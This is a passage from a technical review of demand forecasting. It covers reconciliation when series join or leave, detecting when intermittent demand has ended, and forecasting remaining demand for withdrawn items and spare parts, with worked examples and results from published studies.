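The size of the hierarchy mattered more. With 510 short series, MinT increased the average error of ARIMA forecasts by 2.2 per cent, and the error at the lowest level by 10.5 per cent. The iterative method reduced the average error by 4.2 per cent, and variance weights reduced it by more than 3 per cent. But on real semiconductor sales in 110 product categories, ordinary MinT did best with both ARIMA and exponential smoothing. For a large range with many new items, variance weights are a sensible starting point because they need only one number per series.

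### Missing forecasts and changing membership

Standard MinT needs a forecast for every series. Hollyman, Petropoulos and Tipping (2024), in *Scaleable Dynamic Forecast Reconciliation*, describe a method that accepts additional forecasts for any subset. It starts with a baseline model that gives every item a mean, a variance and covariances with other items. An outside forecast then revises the baseline. If the only outside forecast is 1,000 for the category, item $i$ changes by

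$$\frac{\operatorname{cov}(y_i,T)}{\operatorname{var}(T)}\,(1{,}000-950)$$

where $T$ is the category total. With the item variances used above and independent errors, A and B each gain 8.3 blenders, D gains 33.3 and C gains nothing.

A forecast for one item can also change the forecast for another. In one of the paper's examples, two items have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5, so raising the first item's forecast by 0.1 raises the second's by 0.05. Hollyman and colleagues leave revisions between items out of their final method because estimates of the covariances are too noisy. Their experiments also used one outside forecast for every series, so they did not test how well the method works when some series lack one. A new item still needs a baseline, which has to come from similar items.

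Most work on reconciliation assumes a fixed list of series, and researchers often avoid turnover by using broader groups. *Forecast reconciliation for vaccine supply chain optimization* (2023) uses only the top three of five product levels so that each series has enough data. Steinmeister and Pauly merged newer semiconductor categories into larger ones. Grouping makes the estimates more stable, but forecasters still have to divide the group forecasts between items. *A Forecast Combination Framework for Hierarchical and Grouped Time Series Reconciliation* (2026) shows that the usual formulas also work when some branches have more levels than others, which helps when a new category does not yet have subcategories.

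The method that comes closest to handling changes in membership applies to time periods instead of products. *Enhancing Forecasts Using Real-Time Data Flow and Hierarchical Forecast Reconciliation* (2024) describes it for a yearly forecast made up of half-years and quarters. Once two quarters have passed, the method removes them from the hierarchy and reconciles the forecasts for the rest of the year.

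A shop can similarly build a separate list of items for each future period. If C leaves after week three of a six-week forecast, it belongs only in the first three lists. Its past sales should stay in the category's history, since removing them would make last month's total 900 instead of 1,000.

### When a tree model forecasts the total

Reconciliation also depends on a reasonable category forecast. Islam and Mohammed (2026) found in *Global tree forecasters collapse at the hierarchical aggregate* that a global tree-based model can fail badly when trained on individual series and then used to forecast their total directly.

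A decision tree's forecast is an average of values from its training data, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. Models that add up many trees have no such strict limit, but in Islam and Mohammed's tests they never exceeded it either. If the total is $g$ times the largest training value, the forecast is therefore too low by at least

$$1-\frac{1}{g}$$

If no blender has ever sold more than 560 in a month, a total of 1,000 gives a $g$ of 1.79 and a forecast at least 44 per cent too low. Reconciliation would then spread the error to the items. With a category forecast of 560, equal weights and C held at zero, the forecasts for A, B and D would each fall by 97.5 blenders, taking D's from 150 to 52.5.

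The forecast of the total was 30 to 50 times too low on data from an online marketplace for business services. It was 496 times too low on monthly M5 data, where the total was 113 times the largest series. In a simulation, the error was 34 per cent even when the total was 1.15 times the largest series.

Islam and Mohammed tested three remedies: scaling each series by its own average (the usual method), adding the total to the training data with a large weight, and training the model on changes from the same month a year earlier. The table gives percentage errors for the total, first for forecasts one month ahead and then for forecasts that use earlier forecasts as inputs.

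| Data | No remedy | Scaling | Weighted total | Yearly changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace | 97.8 / 98.0 | 5.4 / 8.2 | 15.1 / 27.1 | 11.0 / 10.9 |
| M5 | 99.8 / 99.8 | 8.2 / 17.9 | 14.7 / 33.6 | 10.0 / 10.0 |
| Australian tourism | 96.1 / 96.1 | 9.6 / 10.4 | 14.0 / 15.0 | 4.6 / 4.5 |
| Simulated | 93.2 / 93.5 | 11.7 / 17.2 | 14.9 / 61.4 | 6.9 / 6.6 |

Scaling did best on the marketplace data, while yearly changes were the most dependable for longer forecasts. Neither suits an item that has just launched, because it has no average of its own and no sales from a year ago. Islam and Mohammed suggest using the weighted total for new items but did not test it on them.

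A shop can avoid the problem by adding up the tree model's item forecasts or by fitting a separate model to the category's own history. The separate model is usually better for reconciliation because it gives a second estimate of the total. Even with these remedies, the tree models forecast the total only about as accurately as repeating the value from a year earlier.

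## Detecting that a series may have ended

The chain of shops could hold blender C's forecast at zero because it had withdrawn C itself. Many ends come without an announcement. A customer changes supplier, or the last machine that uses a spare part goes for scrap, and the forecaster sees only a run of zeros. The forecast then has to combine two estimates:

$$\text{expected demand} = P(\text{still active})\times\text{demand if active}$$

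If an item sells 2 units a week while active and has a 50 per cent chance of still being active, its expected demand is 1 unit a week. That figure is sensible for adding into a total over many such items, but it describes the single item badly, because sales will be either about 2 a week or nothing. A shop deciding whether to reorder therefore needs the probability that the item is still active as well as the forecast.

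Unused stock can build up when nobody notices that demand for a part has ended. Teunter, Syntetos and Babai (2011), in *Intermittent demand*, cite a petrochemical company where 54 per cent of the parts in stock had had no demand for five years.

### Why Croston's forecast freezes

Ordinary exponential smoothing moves its forecast a fixed fraction of the way towards each new observation. With intermittent demand, the forecast is therefore highest just after a sale, which is when the shop reorders. Croston's method, published in 1972 and now standard in planning software, avoids this by keeping separate averages of the size of a sale, $\hat z$, and the interval between sales, $\hat T$. After a sale of $y_t$ units that came $T_t$ periods after the previous one, the updates are

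$$\hat z_t=\hat z_{t-1}+\alpha(y_t-\hat z_{t-1}),\qquad \hat T_t=\hat T_{t-1}+\beta(T_t-\hat T_{t-1})$$

and the forecast per period is $\hat z_t/\hat T_t$. The smoothing constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$, between 0 and 1, set the weight of the newest observation.

Suppose an item sells in 40 per cent of periods, 5 units at a time. The average interval between sales is 2.5 periods, so the forecast is 5/2.5 = 2 units per period. Croston's method updates the average sale size and the average interval only when a sale occurs, so if the item never sells again, the forecast stays at 2. A common variant, the Syntetos–Boylan approximation (SBA), multiplies the forecast by $1-\beta/2$ because Croston's forecast is slightly too high on average. With $\beta$ = 0.1, the SBA forecast is 1.9, and it also stays the same if sales stop.

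*Forecasting Intermittent Demand by Hyperbolic-Exponential Smoothing* (Prestwich, Tarim and colleagues, 2013) mentions an inventory company that used Croston's method and had to add its own rule to forecast zero after two years without demand.

### Forecasts that fall after each empty period

Teunter and colleagues replaced the interval with the probability of a sale, which a program can update in every period. Their method is known as TSB, after their initials. If there is a sale in period $t$,

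$$\hat p_t=\hat p_{t-1}+\beta(1-\hat p_{t-1}),\qquad \hat z_t=\hat z_{t-1}+\alpha(y_t-\hat z_{t-1})$$

and if there is none,

$$\hat p_t=(1-\beta)\,\hat p_{t-1},\qquad \hat z_t=\hat z_{t-1}$$

The forecast is $\hat p_t\hat z_t$. For the item above, it starts at 0.4 × 5 = 2, the same as Croston's forecast. With $\beta$ = 0.1, each empty period cuts it by a tenth, so after 12 empty periods it is 2 × 0.9¹², or about 0.56.

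Two other methods keep Croston's averages but lower the forecast as the current gap grows. If $\tau$ periods have passed since the last sale, the hyperbolic method of Prestwich and colleagues forecasts

$$\frac{\hat z}{\hat T+\beta\tau/2}$$

while the linear-decay method in *Intermittency and Obsolescence* forecasts

$$\frac{\hat z}{\hat T}\left(1-\frac{\beta\tau}{2\hat T}\right)$$

and stays at zero once the bracket reaches zero.

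TSB needs a smaller $\beta$ to be comparable with the others, because it updates its probability every period, while Croston's method updates its interval only after a sale. Babai, Syntetos and Teunter (2014), in *Intermittent demand forecasting*, show that TSB adapts at about the same speed if $\beta$ is multiplied by the sale probability, which here gives 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. The table includes TSB with both values.

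| Empty periods | Croston | TSB, β = 0.1 | TSB, β = 0.04 | Hyperbolic | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 12 | 2 | 0.56 | 1.23 | 1.61 | 1.52 |
| 24 | 2 | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.35 | 1.04 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 1.00 | 0 |

Only the linear method's forecast reaches zero. The TSB and hyperbolic forecasts approach it, and TSB's soon gets small enough to round to zero. The linear method takes $2\hat T/\beta$ periods, which is 50 here. For a part that sells once every 20 months, it takes 400 months, or 33 years, which is little better than never reaching zero.

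TSB's forecasts after the last sale add up to 20 units with $\beta$ = 0.1 and to 50 with $\beta$ = 0.04. The linear method's forecasts also add up to about 50, while the sum of the hyperbolic method's forecasts grows without limit. *Intermittency and Obsolescence* ranks the linear method first, partly because in the very long run it has the smallest error in nearly every period, as would any method whose forecasts reach zero.

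A later variant, proposed in *A new method to forecast intermittent demand* (Babai, Dallery and colleagues, 2019), keeps the SBA forecast unchanged until the current gap exceeds the estimated interval, then updates it every period, much as TSB does. For the example item, the forecast would start to fall with the third empty period.

### The probability that a series is still active

None of these methods estimates whether the item has ended. TSB's $\hat p$ falls by the same fraction whether the item has become less popular or has ended, and the speed of the fall depends on a smoothing constant, not on how often such items end. A small probability model represents the two explanations separately.

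Suppose an item has just made a sale, so it is certainly active. At the start of every later period it ends with probability $h$, its ending hazard. If it survives, it makes a sale in that period with probability $p$. An item that is still active after $k$ periods without a sale must have survived and sold nothing $k$ times in a row, which has probability $r^k$, where

$$r=(1-h)(1-p)$$

The alternative is that the item ended at the start of some period $j$, after $j-1$ periods of surviving without a sale. That has probability $r^{j-1}h$, and adding up over every $j$ from 1 to $k$ gives $h(1-r^k)/(1-r)$. By Bayes' rule,

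$$P(\text{active}\mid k\text{ zeros})=\frac{r^k}{r^k+h\,\dfrac{1-r^k}{1-r}}$$

With a hazard of 0.02 and a sale probability of 0.3, $r$ is 0.98 × 0.7 = 0.686. After ten zeros, $r^{10}$ is 0.0231 and the other term is 0.0622, so the probability that the item is still active is 0.0231/0.0853, or about 0.27. If it sells 5 units at a time, the forecast for the next period is 0.27 × 0.98 × 0.3 × 5, or about 0.4 units. The factor of 0.98 accounts for the chance that the item ends before the next period's sales.

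| Zeros in a row | Sale probability 0.3, hazard 0.02 | Sale probability 0.05, hazard 0.02 | Sale probability 0.3, hazard 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| 30 | Under 0.01 | 0.31 | Under 0.01 |

About 33 zeros from a slow item are as strong a sign that it has ended as ten zeros from the faster one. A single cut-off for the whole panel, such as two years without demand, will therefore flag some items too late and others too early.

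This forecast also falls more slowly than TSB's at first and faster later. For the earlier item, with a sale probability of 0.4 and a hazard of 0.02, the forecast is 1.65 after three zeros, compared with 1.46 for TSB with $\beta$ = 0.1. After 12 zeros it is 0.07, compared with 0.56. A short gap is normal for such an item and hardly changes the estimate, but a gap of 12 periods would be very unusual if the item were still active.

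The formula assumes the same sale probability in every period, but the forecaster can update the estimate one period at a time instead. If $A$ is the probability that the item is active at the start of period $t$, after allowing for the hazard, then a zero changes it to

$$\frac{A(1-p_t)}{1-Ap_t}$$

and a sale changes it to 1. The sale probability $p_t$ can then follow the season, so that a December without sales says little about a garden hose. In a stockout $p_t$ is zero, and the missing sales have no effect at all.

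A more serious difficulty is that nobody knows $p$ exactly, especially for a new item. Suppose half of all new items have a sale probability of 0.3 and half 0.05, and one of them sells in its first period and then not for ten. The early sale makes 0.3 six times as likely as 0.05, but the ten zeros then make 0.05 much more plausible. With a hazard of 0.02, the probability that the item is still active is 0.55 if we allow for both values of $p$, compared with 0.27 if we assume $p = 0.3$.

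Marketing researchers have worked on the same problem with customers who leave without saying so. A 1987 model by Schmittlein and others gives the probability that a customer is still "alive", given past purchases (Fader and Hardie, 2005, *A Note on Deriving the Pareto/NBD Model and Related Expressions*). *Customer-Base Analysis in a Discrete-Time Noncontractual Setting* (Fader, Hardie and Shang, 2010) develops a version for purchases counted period by period. This version lets the chances of buying and of leaving vary from customer to customer, which deals with the uncertainty about $p$ in the same way as the example above.

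### Estimating hazards from unfinished lifetimes

The hazard has to be estimated from other items. Most of those are usually still on sale, and leaving them out is a serious mistake. Suppose a shop has sold 40 kettle models. Twelve have ended, after a combined 120 quarters on sale, and the other 28 have been on sale for a combined 480 quarters so far. Counting only the ended models gives a hazard of 12/120, or 10 per cent a quarter. That is too high, because the models that have already ended are mostly the short-lived ones. The 12 endings occurred over all 600 quarters, so the estimate should be 12/600, or 2 per cent.

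If the hazard changes with age, the forecaster repeats the calculation for each age. An item counts as at risk for as long as the shop has observed it, then leaves the table without counting as an ending. The figures below are invented.

| Year on sale | Items at risk | Ended during the year | Still on sale, but no older yet | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 70 | 14 | 16 | 0.20 |
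| 3 | 40 | 4 | 36 | 0.10 |

The chance of lasting three years is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 65 per cent. Simply subtracting the 28 items that have ended from the original 100 would give 72 per cent, but that counts 36 items that are not yet three years old as having lasted three years. Items launched before the records begin should count only for the periods the records cover, because similar items that ended earlier are missing from the records.

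Small groups need partial pooling here too. Three kettles observed for a total of 50 quarters without an ending would give a hazard of zero, so the estimated probability that any of them had ended would always be zero. If the wider category has a hazard of 0.02 and the forecaster gives it the weight of 100 quarters, the estimate becomes (2 + 0)/(100 + 50), or about 0.013.

Van Jaarsveld and Dekker (2010, *Estimating obsolescence risk from demand data*) estimated the obsolescence risk of groups of service parts from how similar groups had behaved in the past. Their case study used mainly demand data, so experts did not have to judge each part.

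A forecaster who has only demand data cannot be sure which items have ended. The estimated hazard will be too high if all quiet items are counted as ended, and too low if they are all counted as active. With enough data, the forecaster can estimate hazards and sale probabilities together, as Fader and colleagues do for customers. A shop that records withdrawal dates does not need to infer the endings of items it withdrew itself.

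### Tests on simulated demand

In 2011, Teunter and colleagues tested TSB on simulated items whose demand over 120 periods was steady, declined in a straight line to zero, or stopped suddenly after 60 periods. TSB did better than Croston's method and SBA when demand declined or stopped.

Prestwich and colleagues repeated the design with 100 runs. In one experiment, the sale probability fell steadily from 0.5 to zero and sale sizes varied widely. At each method's best settings, total absolute error divided by total demand was 1.499 for TSB, 1.591 for the hyperbolic method, 1.599 for SBA and 1.735 for Croston's. TSB did best with a large $\beta$ of 0.3. On steady demand, small constants generally gave the lowest squared errors, so a forecaster must choose between reacting quickly to an end and ignoring ordinary gaps. The hyperbolic method was less sensitive to a poor choice of constants.

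*Intermittency and Obsolescence* compared TSB with the hyperbolic and linear methods in 1,000 runs, each with 1,000 test periods, in which sales stopped suddenly halfway through. The methods' root mean squared errors never differed by more than 3 per cent. For items with a sale probability of 0.2 and very variable sizes, the errors were 1.747 for TSB, 1.748 for linear decay and 1.751 for the hyperbolic method. Most of the error probably comes from random variation in the 500 periods before the stop, which no choice of decay can reduce.

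### Tests on real demand

TSB has performed less well on real data. In a 2014 study, Babai and colleagues tested it on 3,000 items from the car industry with 24 months of data, and 5,000 spare parts from Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF) with 84 months. They also looked separately at items whose average demand fell from each part of the record to the next. The table gives mean squared errors.

| Method | Car industry, all | Car industry, 469 declining | RAF, all | RAF, 190 declining |
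|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing | 75.0 | 35.2 | 233.8 | 60.6 |
| Croston | 75.1 | 35.1 | 232.9 | 67.2 |
| SBA | 74.9 | 31.3 | 231.0 | 61.3 |
| TSB | 75.0 | 34.8 | 232.2 | 61.3 |

The methods performed almost equally well over all items combined. SBA, which freezes its forecast when demand stops, was clearly best on the declining car items. On the declining RAF parts, TSB beat Croston's method but not plain exponential smoothing. The ranking changed again when Babai and colleagues simulated stock control. TSB had a small advantage on the declining car items, while Croston's method gave the best balance of stock and shortages on the RAF parts, including the declining ones.

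These items are an imperfect test of detecting an end, because a series can decline without ending and the car items sold in at least half of all months on average. The results show more clearly that choosing the smoothing constants separately for each part made the forecasts worse. TSB's error on the RAF data rose from 232 to 262, so it is better to choose one set of constants for the whole panel.

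*Intermittency and Obsolescence* has a larger sample of probable endings. Of 8,727 spare parts with two years of monthly data, 5,145 averaged more than 0.1 units a month in the first year and less than 0.1 in the second. On those parts, the root mean squared error relative to a naive forecast was 0.785 for linear decay, 0.787 for exponential smoothing and 0.793 for both TSB and the hyperbolic method. These figures are from the paper's table, and the ranking in its text is different. The differences in error are tiny, and each method used the constants that worked best on the test year.

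Another approach is to look for the decline in quarterly or half-yearly totals, which have fewer zeros to obscure it. *Intermittent demand, inventory obsolescence, and temporal aggregation forecasts* (2023) combines forecasts made from monthly data with forecasts made from longer blocks, giving the longer blocks at least as much weight. This combination had the lowest bias and error on 147 declining items from the same car-industry data. However, the study chose items whose demand fell in each successive half-year, including the last one, which it used to test the forecasts. A forecaster could not have identified these items in advance, and their certain decline in the test period favours any method that forecasts a decline.

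Two studies from September 2026 add newer models to the comparison. Kislinskii and Hameed (2026), in *Are Gradient Boosting Models Suitable for Intermittent Demand Forecasting?*, tested eight methods on the RAF parts. TSB's scaled error (RMSSE) was 11 per cent lower than SBA's over a three-month test period, but the two were practically equal over 12 months. The best method combined IMAPA, which averages forecasts made at several levels of time aggregation, with a tree model that predicted whether there would be any demand. Its RMSSE over three months was 0.417, compared with 0.456 for TSB. The study does not report separate results for parts whose demand ended.

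*Accuracy Is Not Service* (Chin, Cheng and Gunawan, 2026) compared 38 methods for a logistics company and replayed 20,330 real orders, counting an order as filled only if every part in it was available. Stock is reported relative to the stock held under a method that repeats the last observation.

| Method | Scaled error | Orders filled | Stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted moving average | 0.80 | 55.8% | 0.96 |
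| TSB | 1.51 | 79.3% | 1.22 |
| Croston | 3.38 | 85.8% | 1.42 |

TSB had less than half of Croston's error and needed 14 per cent less stock, but filled fewer orders. Across all 38 methods, lower error tended to go with worse service, partly because higher forecasts lead to more stock. When Chin and colleagues gave each method the safety stock that minimised its own costs, the relationship weakened and was no longer statistically significant.

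The simulations support lowering the forecast during a long gap, but the tests on real items do not establish which method does this best. None of these tests scored the estimated probability that an item is still active on items with known end dates, which would be the most direct check.

### Dropping a live item or stocking a dead one

When to treat a series as ended depends on the cost of losing sales by giving up too early and the cost of holding unwanted stock by waiting too long. Suppose the shop is considering one more unit of the item with a sale probability of 0.3 and a hazard of 0.02, and will write the unit off if it does not sell within ten periods. If the item is active now, the probability of at least one sale in those ten periods is 0.91. After ten periods without a sale, the item is active with probability 0.27, so the unit sells with probability 0.27 × 0.91, or about 0.25.

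A kettle that earns £10 if it sells and loses £20 if it does not has an expected gain of £2.50 and an expected loss of £15, so the shop should not buy it. A machine part that costs £200 to write off but saves £5,000 in lost production if needed has an expected saving of about £1,240 and an expected loss of £150. The same calculation at other gap lengths gives a stopping point of six empty periods for the kettle and 16 for the part, although the evidence about the two items is identical.

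Lowering the forecast faster does not always prevent dead stock. Many shops order up to a target level, so they reorder only when something sells. After the last sale, they replace the units sold and then order nothing more, whichever forecasting method they use. Lowering the forecast sooner saves money mainly when demand fades gradually, when the shop can return or sell off its surplus, or when a system orders the forecast quantity every period.

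Once the shop drops an item, later zero sales are no longer evidence that the decision was right, so the shop should record any requests for it. A single request returns the probability that demand is still active to 1.

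## Forecasting the remaining demand of an item being withdrawn

When an organisation withdraws an item itself, it usually knows the date in advance. The forecaster has to estimate how much demand remains and how much of it the organisation must meet. Both amounts depend on whether production, sale or service is ending, because these often stop years apart.

| Event | What stops | What continues |
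|---|---|---|
| End of production | The factory's need for components | Sales of the remaining stock, and demand for spare parts |
| End of sale | Sales of the product | Owners' demand for spare parts |
| End of service | The maker's duty to supply parts | Breakdowns, which owners must deal with themselves |

*End-of-life service* (Teunter and Fortuin, 1998) describes how the electronics company Philips supplied spare parts for television sets for eight years. Because service periods were typically much longer than production periods, the service department placed one large final order when production ended.

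A supplier can also stop making a part while the product is still on sale. *Long-Term Challenges in Demand Forecasting and Dissemination* (Goldsmith, 2025), a doctoral thesis based on a car maker's data, gives two common reasons: the technology has become outdated, or orders have become too small to be worth filling.

### One order for sixty months

A last-time buy has to cover all the remaining demand at once. Suppose demand for a car part is now 20 a month and falling by 5 per cent a month, and the car maker must supply the part for another 60 months. Next month's expected demand is 19, and the expected total is

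$$20\,(0.95+0.95^2+\dots+0.95^{60})=\frac{20\times 0.95\times(1-0.95^{60})}{0.05}\approx 362$$

If the forecast stayed at 20 a month, it would total 1,200 parts over five years, more than three times as many. Cutting it to zero at the end of production would leave the car maker with no parts for repairs during those years.

An order of 362 would still run out about half the time, so the car maker needs a safety margin. Calculating the margin month by month makes it far too large. Demand in the first month has a 95 per cent chance of being 26 or less, and the corresponding figures for all 60 months add up to 598. Demand could reach that total only if nearly every month were unusually busy. Busy and quiet months largely cancel out, so the order should be based on the distribution of the total. If the monthly demands are independent and follow Poisson distributions, the total also follows a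 Poisson distribution. Its standard deviation is the square root of 362, or about 19, and an order of 394 would have a 95 per cent chance of being enough.

That calculation treats the rate of decline as certain. The table shows what happens if it is a little slower or faster.

| Monthly decline | Expected total | 95 per cent point |
|---|---|---|
| 4 per cent | 439 | 473 |
| 5 per cent | 362 | 394 |
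| 6 per cent | 306 | 335 |
| Any of the three, equally likely | 369 | 460 |

An error of one percentage point in the rate of decline changes the expected total by 57 or 76 parts, while the margin for monthly noise is 32. In the last row, noise accounts for 11 per cent of the variance, and the rest comes from not knowing the rate of decline.

The 95 per cent point is the right order for a company that loses 19 times as much from being one part short as from having one left over. A company with a lower ratio should order less.

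### Models of steady decline

In *Forecasting and Scheduling for Past-Model Replacement Parts*, Moore (1971) found traditional forecasting rules unsuitable for parts with decaying demand and proposed estimating the requirement "for all-time into the future". Moore fitted curves to the logarithm of sales. Goldsmith points out that this does not work for parts with no demand in some months, because zero has no logarithm.

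Fortuin (1981), in *Reduction of the All-Time Requirement for Spare Parts*, divides a part's life into an initial, a repeat and a final phase. Fortuin had published a model for long service periods a year earlier. In Goldsmith's account, it assumes that demand in period $t$ is normally distributed with mean

$$\mu_t = C g^{\,t-1}$$

where $C$ is the demand in the first period of the decline and $g$ is the fraction that remains from one period to the next. Fortuin put $g$ at 0.7 a year for consumer-electronics parts, which is a decline of about 2.9 per cent a month.

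The model has two weaknesses for slow-selling parts. Its normal distribution allows negative demand, which matters once a part sells only one or two units a month. It also takes the level from a single period, so any error in that period's figure carries over to the whole forecast. If average demand is 20 a month, one month's figure has a standard deviation of 22 per cent of that average.

The model that Goldsmith developed with Sachs and Boylan avoids both problems. Demand in month $t$ follows a Poisson distribution with mean $\lambda_0\rho^t$, where $\lambda_0$ is the level when the decline begins and $\rho$ is the fraction that remains each month, 0.95 in the example. With $n$ months of history, the most likely value of $\rho$ solves

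$$\frac{1}{1-\rho}-\frac{n\rho^n}{1-\rho^n}=\frac{\sum_t t\,y_t}{\sum_t y_t}$$

The right-hand side is the average month in which customers ordered the part. Over 24 months of steady demand it would be 12.5, and a decline makes it earlier. It is 10.6 if demand falls by 4 per cent a month, 10.1 at 5 per cent and 9.6 at 6 per cent. Moving this average half a month earlier can lower the expected total from 439 to 362.

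If the part's demand fell to 20 a month over those 24 months, random variation gives the estimated decline a standard error of about half a percentage point. With only 12 months of history, the standard error is about 1.5 points. More data helps less and less, because fewer orders arrive as demand fades. Goldsmith shows that some uncertainty remains however long the record. By the thesis's approximation, the standard error for the example part would still be a quarter of a point even if it were observed until demand died out.

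Data from other parts can supply the missing information. The pooled model uses one value of $\rho$ for all parts but a separate level for each. The average month on the right-hand side is then the average over all parts' orders. Ten parts like the one in the example, each with 12 months of history, would reduce the standard error from 1.5 points to about 0.5, provided they all decline at the same rate.

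### A test on 400 declining car parts

Goldsmith tested the model on monthly demand for 400 parts from 2014 to 2022. Each method forecast total demand over the remaining eight years from the first 12 months of data, or over the remaining seven years from the first 24. For Fortuin's model, Goldsmith took the level from the first month and estimated $g$ for each part.

Each forecast in the test then determined the size of a last-time buy, with a target fill rate of 95 per cent, so that stock should meet 95 per cent of demand. This target is less strict than a 95 per cent chance of never running out. In the example with a known decline of 5 per cent, it requires an order of about 347, while the stricter target requires 394.

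In the table, the error is the MAPE in the total. A positive bias means forecasts were too high on average. Leftover stock is expressed as a percentage of actual demand.

| History and method | Error | Bias | Demand met | Leftover stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months, pooled | 22.1% | −10.0% | 81.7% | 4.7% |
| 12 months, each part alone | 64.5% | +8.5% | 71.1% | 32.8% |
| 12 months, Fortuin | 63.0% | −9.0% | 63.3% | 24.0% |
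| 24 months, pooled | 28.4% | +17.3% | 93.1% | 19.5% |
| 24 months, each part alone | 43.9% | +15.0% | 84.5% | 25.8% |
| 24 months, Fortuin | 51.6% | +2.6% | 74.6% | 24.0% |

With one year of history, pooling cut the error by about two thirds, met more demand and left much less surplus stock. Without pooling, the new model was no more accurate than Fortuin's. Most of the benefit came from the first 50 parts in the pool. The error was 37.8 per cent with ten randomly chosen parts, 25.8 per cent with 50 and 22.6 per cent with 200.

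The pooled forecasts became less accurate with a second year of data, going from too low to too high. This suggests that demand for the parts did not decline at a constant rate, contrary to the model's assumption. The higher fill rate with 24 months of history therefore came partly from overestimating demand, and leftover stock rose from 4.7 to 19.5 per cent.

No method reached the 95 per cent target on average. One likely reason is that the order calculation included Poisson noise but not the uncertainty in the estimated decline. A planner could correct this by calculating the total for many plausible values of $\rho$ and combining the results, as in the last row of the earlier table.

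Pooled forecasts made with 24 months of history were 33.9 per cent too high for slow-selling parts. Some of this overestimation comes from Goldsmith's definition of slow sellers as parts with demand of 12 or less in the final year of the test. Parts that declined faster than expected were more likely to end up in that group.

All 400 parts also showed a sustained decline, which a buyer with 12 months of data could not have been sure of. Some last-time buys come before demand has started to fall. A decline model is no use then, so the forecaster needs either a curve for the whole life cycle, such as the pooled Bass curves of Goldsmith and Sachs, or information about the products that use the part.

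### Counting the products still in use

Installed-base forecasting starts from those products:

$$\text{demand for a part}=\text{units in use}\times\text{failure rate}\times\text{chance of repair}$$

Suppose 40,000 washing machines are in use, 2 per cent of their pumps fail each year, and owners repair 70 per cent of the broken machines. Demand for replacement pumps is then 560 a year. By the following year, owners have scrapped 10 per cent of the machines, but ageing has raised the failure rate to 2.4 per cent. Demand rises to 36,000 × 0.024 × 0.7, or about 605 pumps, even though the maker has stopped selling the machine. With a model fitted to the pump's past demand, it would be difficult to predict when this growth will turn into decline.

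Makers of consumer goods know roughly how many units they have sold, but seldom how many people still use them. Kim, Dekker and Heij, in *Spare part demand forecasting for consumer goods using installed base information*, therefore tried four substitutes for the true number:

- The lifetime base counts every unit younger than the product's average lifetime.
- The warranty base counts only units still under warranty.
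- The economic base counts units that are worth more than the price of the spare part.
- The mixed base does the same but divides owners into five groups, which replace their products at different speeds.

Once sales have ended, the maker can calculate the installed base for every future week, because no new units will be added to it. Kim and colleagues related the logarithm of a part's demand to the logarithm of the installed base and the average age of the units in it. They did not have failure rates, so the fitted relationship had to account for both failures and repair decisions.

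Their data came from Samsung's warehouse for western Europe and covered 18 spare parts for two refrigerators, two televisions and two smartphones. Before comparing the forecasts, they chose the base they expected to work best for each part. For example, they expected owners to replace a compressor throughout the refrigerator's life, but to repair a television only under warranty. They compared their forecasts with those of an autoregressive model, which extrapolates a part's demand from its own past values.

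The table shows errors in total demand for six of the parts. A positive figure means the forecast was too high.

| Part | Base chosen beforehand | Error with that base | Error of extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refrigerator 1, compressor | Lifetime | +64% | +123% |
| Refrigerator 2, compressor | Lifetime | +5% | +81% |
| Refrigerator 2, circuit board | Economic | +294% | −9% |
| Television 1, LCD panel | Warranty | −22% | +460% |
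| Smartphone 2, circuit board | Mixed | +3% | +71% |
| Smartphone 1, back cover | Lifetime | +446% | +353% |

Kim and colleagues report that installed-base forecasts beat extrapolation for 17 of the 18 parts when the best base is picked after the results are known. The base chosen beforehand gave a smaller error in total demand than extrapolation for 14 parts, but its forecasts still missed by more than 50 per cent for six of the 18.

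Two of the results show how such a model can go wrong. For the second refrigerator's circuit board, the model had learned that demand rises with the average age of the units. Average age kept rising after sales ended, so the forecast rose too, while actual demand stayed fairly level. For the LCD panels of both televisions, the economic base gave a forecast of zero, because a new panel cost 40 to 50 per cent as much as a television and a repair no longer seemed worthwhile. Owners still needed panels, probably because repairs under warranty cost them nothing.

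The result for the first refrigerator's compressor is weaker evidence for the method than it seems. In the fitted model, having more units in use lowered demand, which makes no sense, so Kim and colleagues removed that variable. The improvement over extrapolation therefore came only from the average age of the units.

The tests were also easier than a real last-time buy. The two televisions and the first smartphone were on sale for only about a year, which was too short to fit a reliable model, so their forecasts began a year after sales ended. The test for the first refrigerator covered just 36 weeks, although its average lifetime was 13 years. The study didn't include a decline model, so it doesn't show which approach is better once demand has started to fall.

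van den Toorn (2020), in *Forecasting spare part demand*, a bachelor's thesis at Erasmus University Rotterdam, repeated the study with the same data. Of the 90 forecasts, 17 had substantially different errors. The base that Kim and colleagues had chosen beforehand came out best for only six parts, compared with 12 in the original. Plain extrapolation was best for five parts instead of one. Installed-base information still helped in most cases, but the choice of base is much less certain than the original results suggest. Adding estimated failure rates improved only five of the 24 installed-base forecasts for television parts.

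### The last weeks in a shop

Goldsmith suggests that retailers could also use the decline model. The model may suit an item that is slowly losing popularity, but once a shop decides to withdraw an item, the shop's own actions change the sales pattern. Kettle C, a mild example, sold 25 units in the third quarter of 2026, while extrapolating its 15 per cent yearly decline gives about 37. Setting the forecast to zero from October would have been correct for the fourth quarter but would not have fixed the third-quarter error.

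A clearance sale distorts the pattern more. Suppose a chain has 100 shops that each sell two kettles of a certain model a week. The chain plans to withdraw the model after six weeks and halves its price, which triples sales to six a week per shop. The shops have 1,000 of the kettles left when the sale starts, with six in each of half the shops and 14 in each of the rest.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Weeks 4 to 6 | Week 7 | Total |
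|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shops with stock at the start | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Sales | 600 | 300 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Extrapolation | 200 | 200 | 200 | 600 | 200 | 1,400 |
| Extrapolation cut to zero at the planned date | 200 | 200 | 200 | 600 | 0 | 1,200 |

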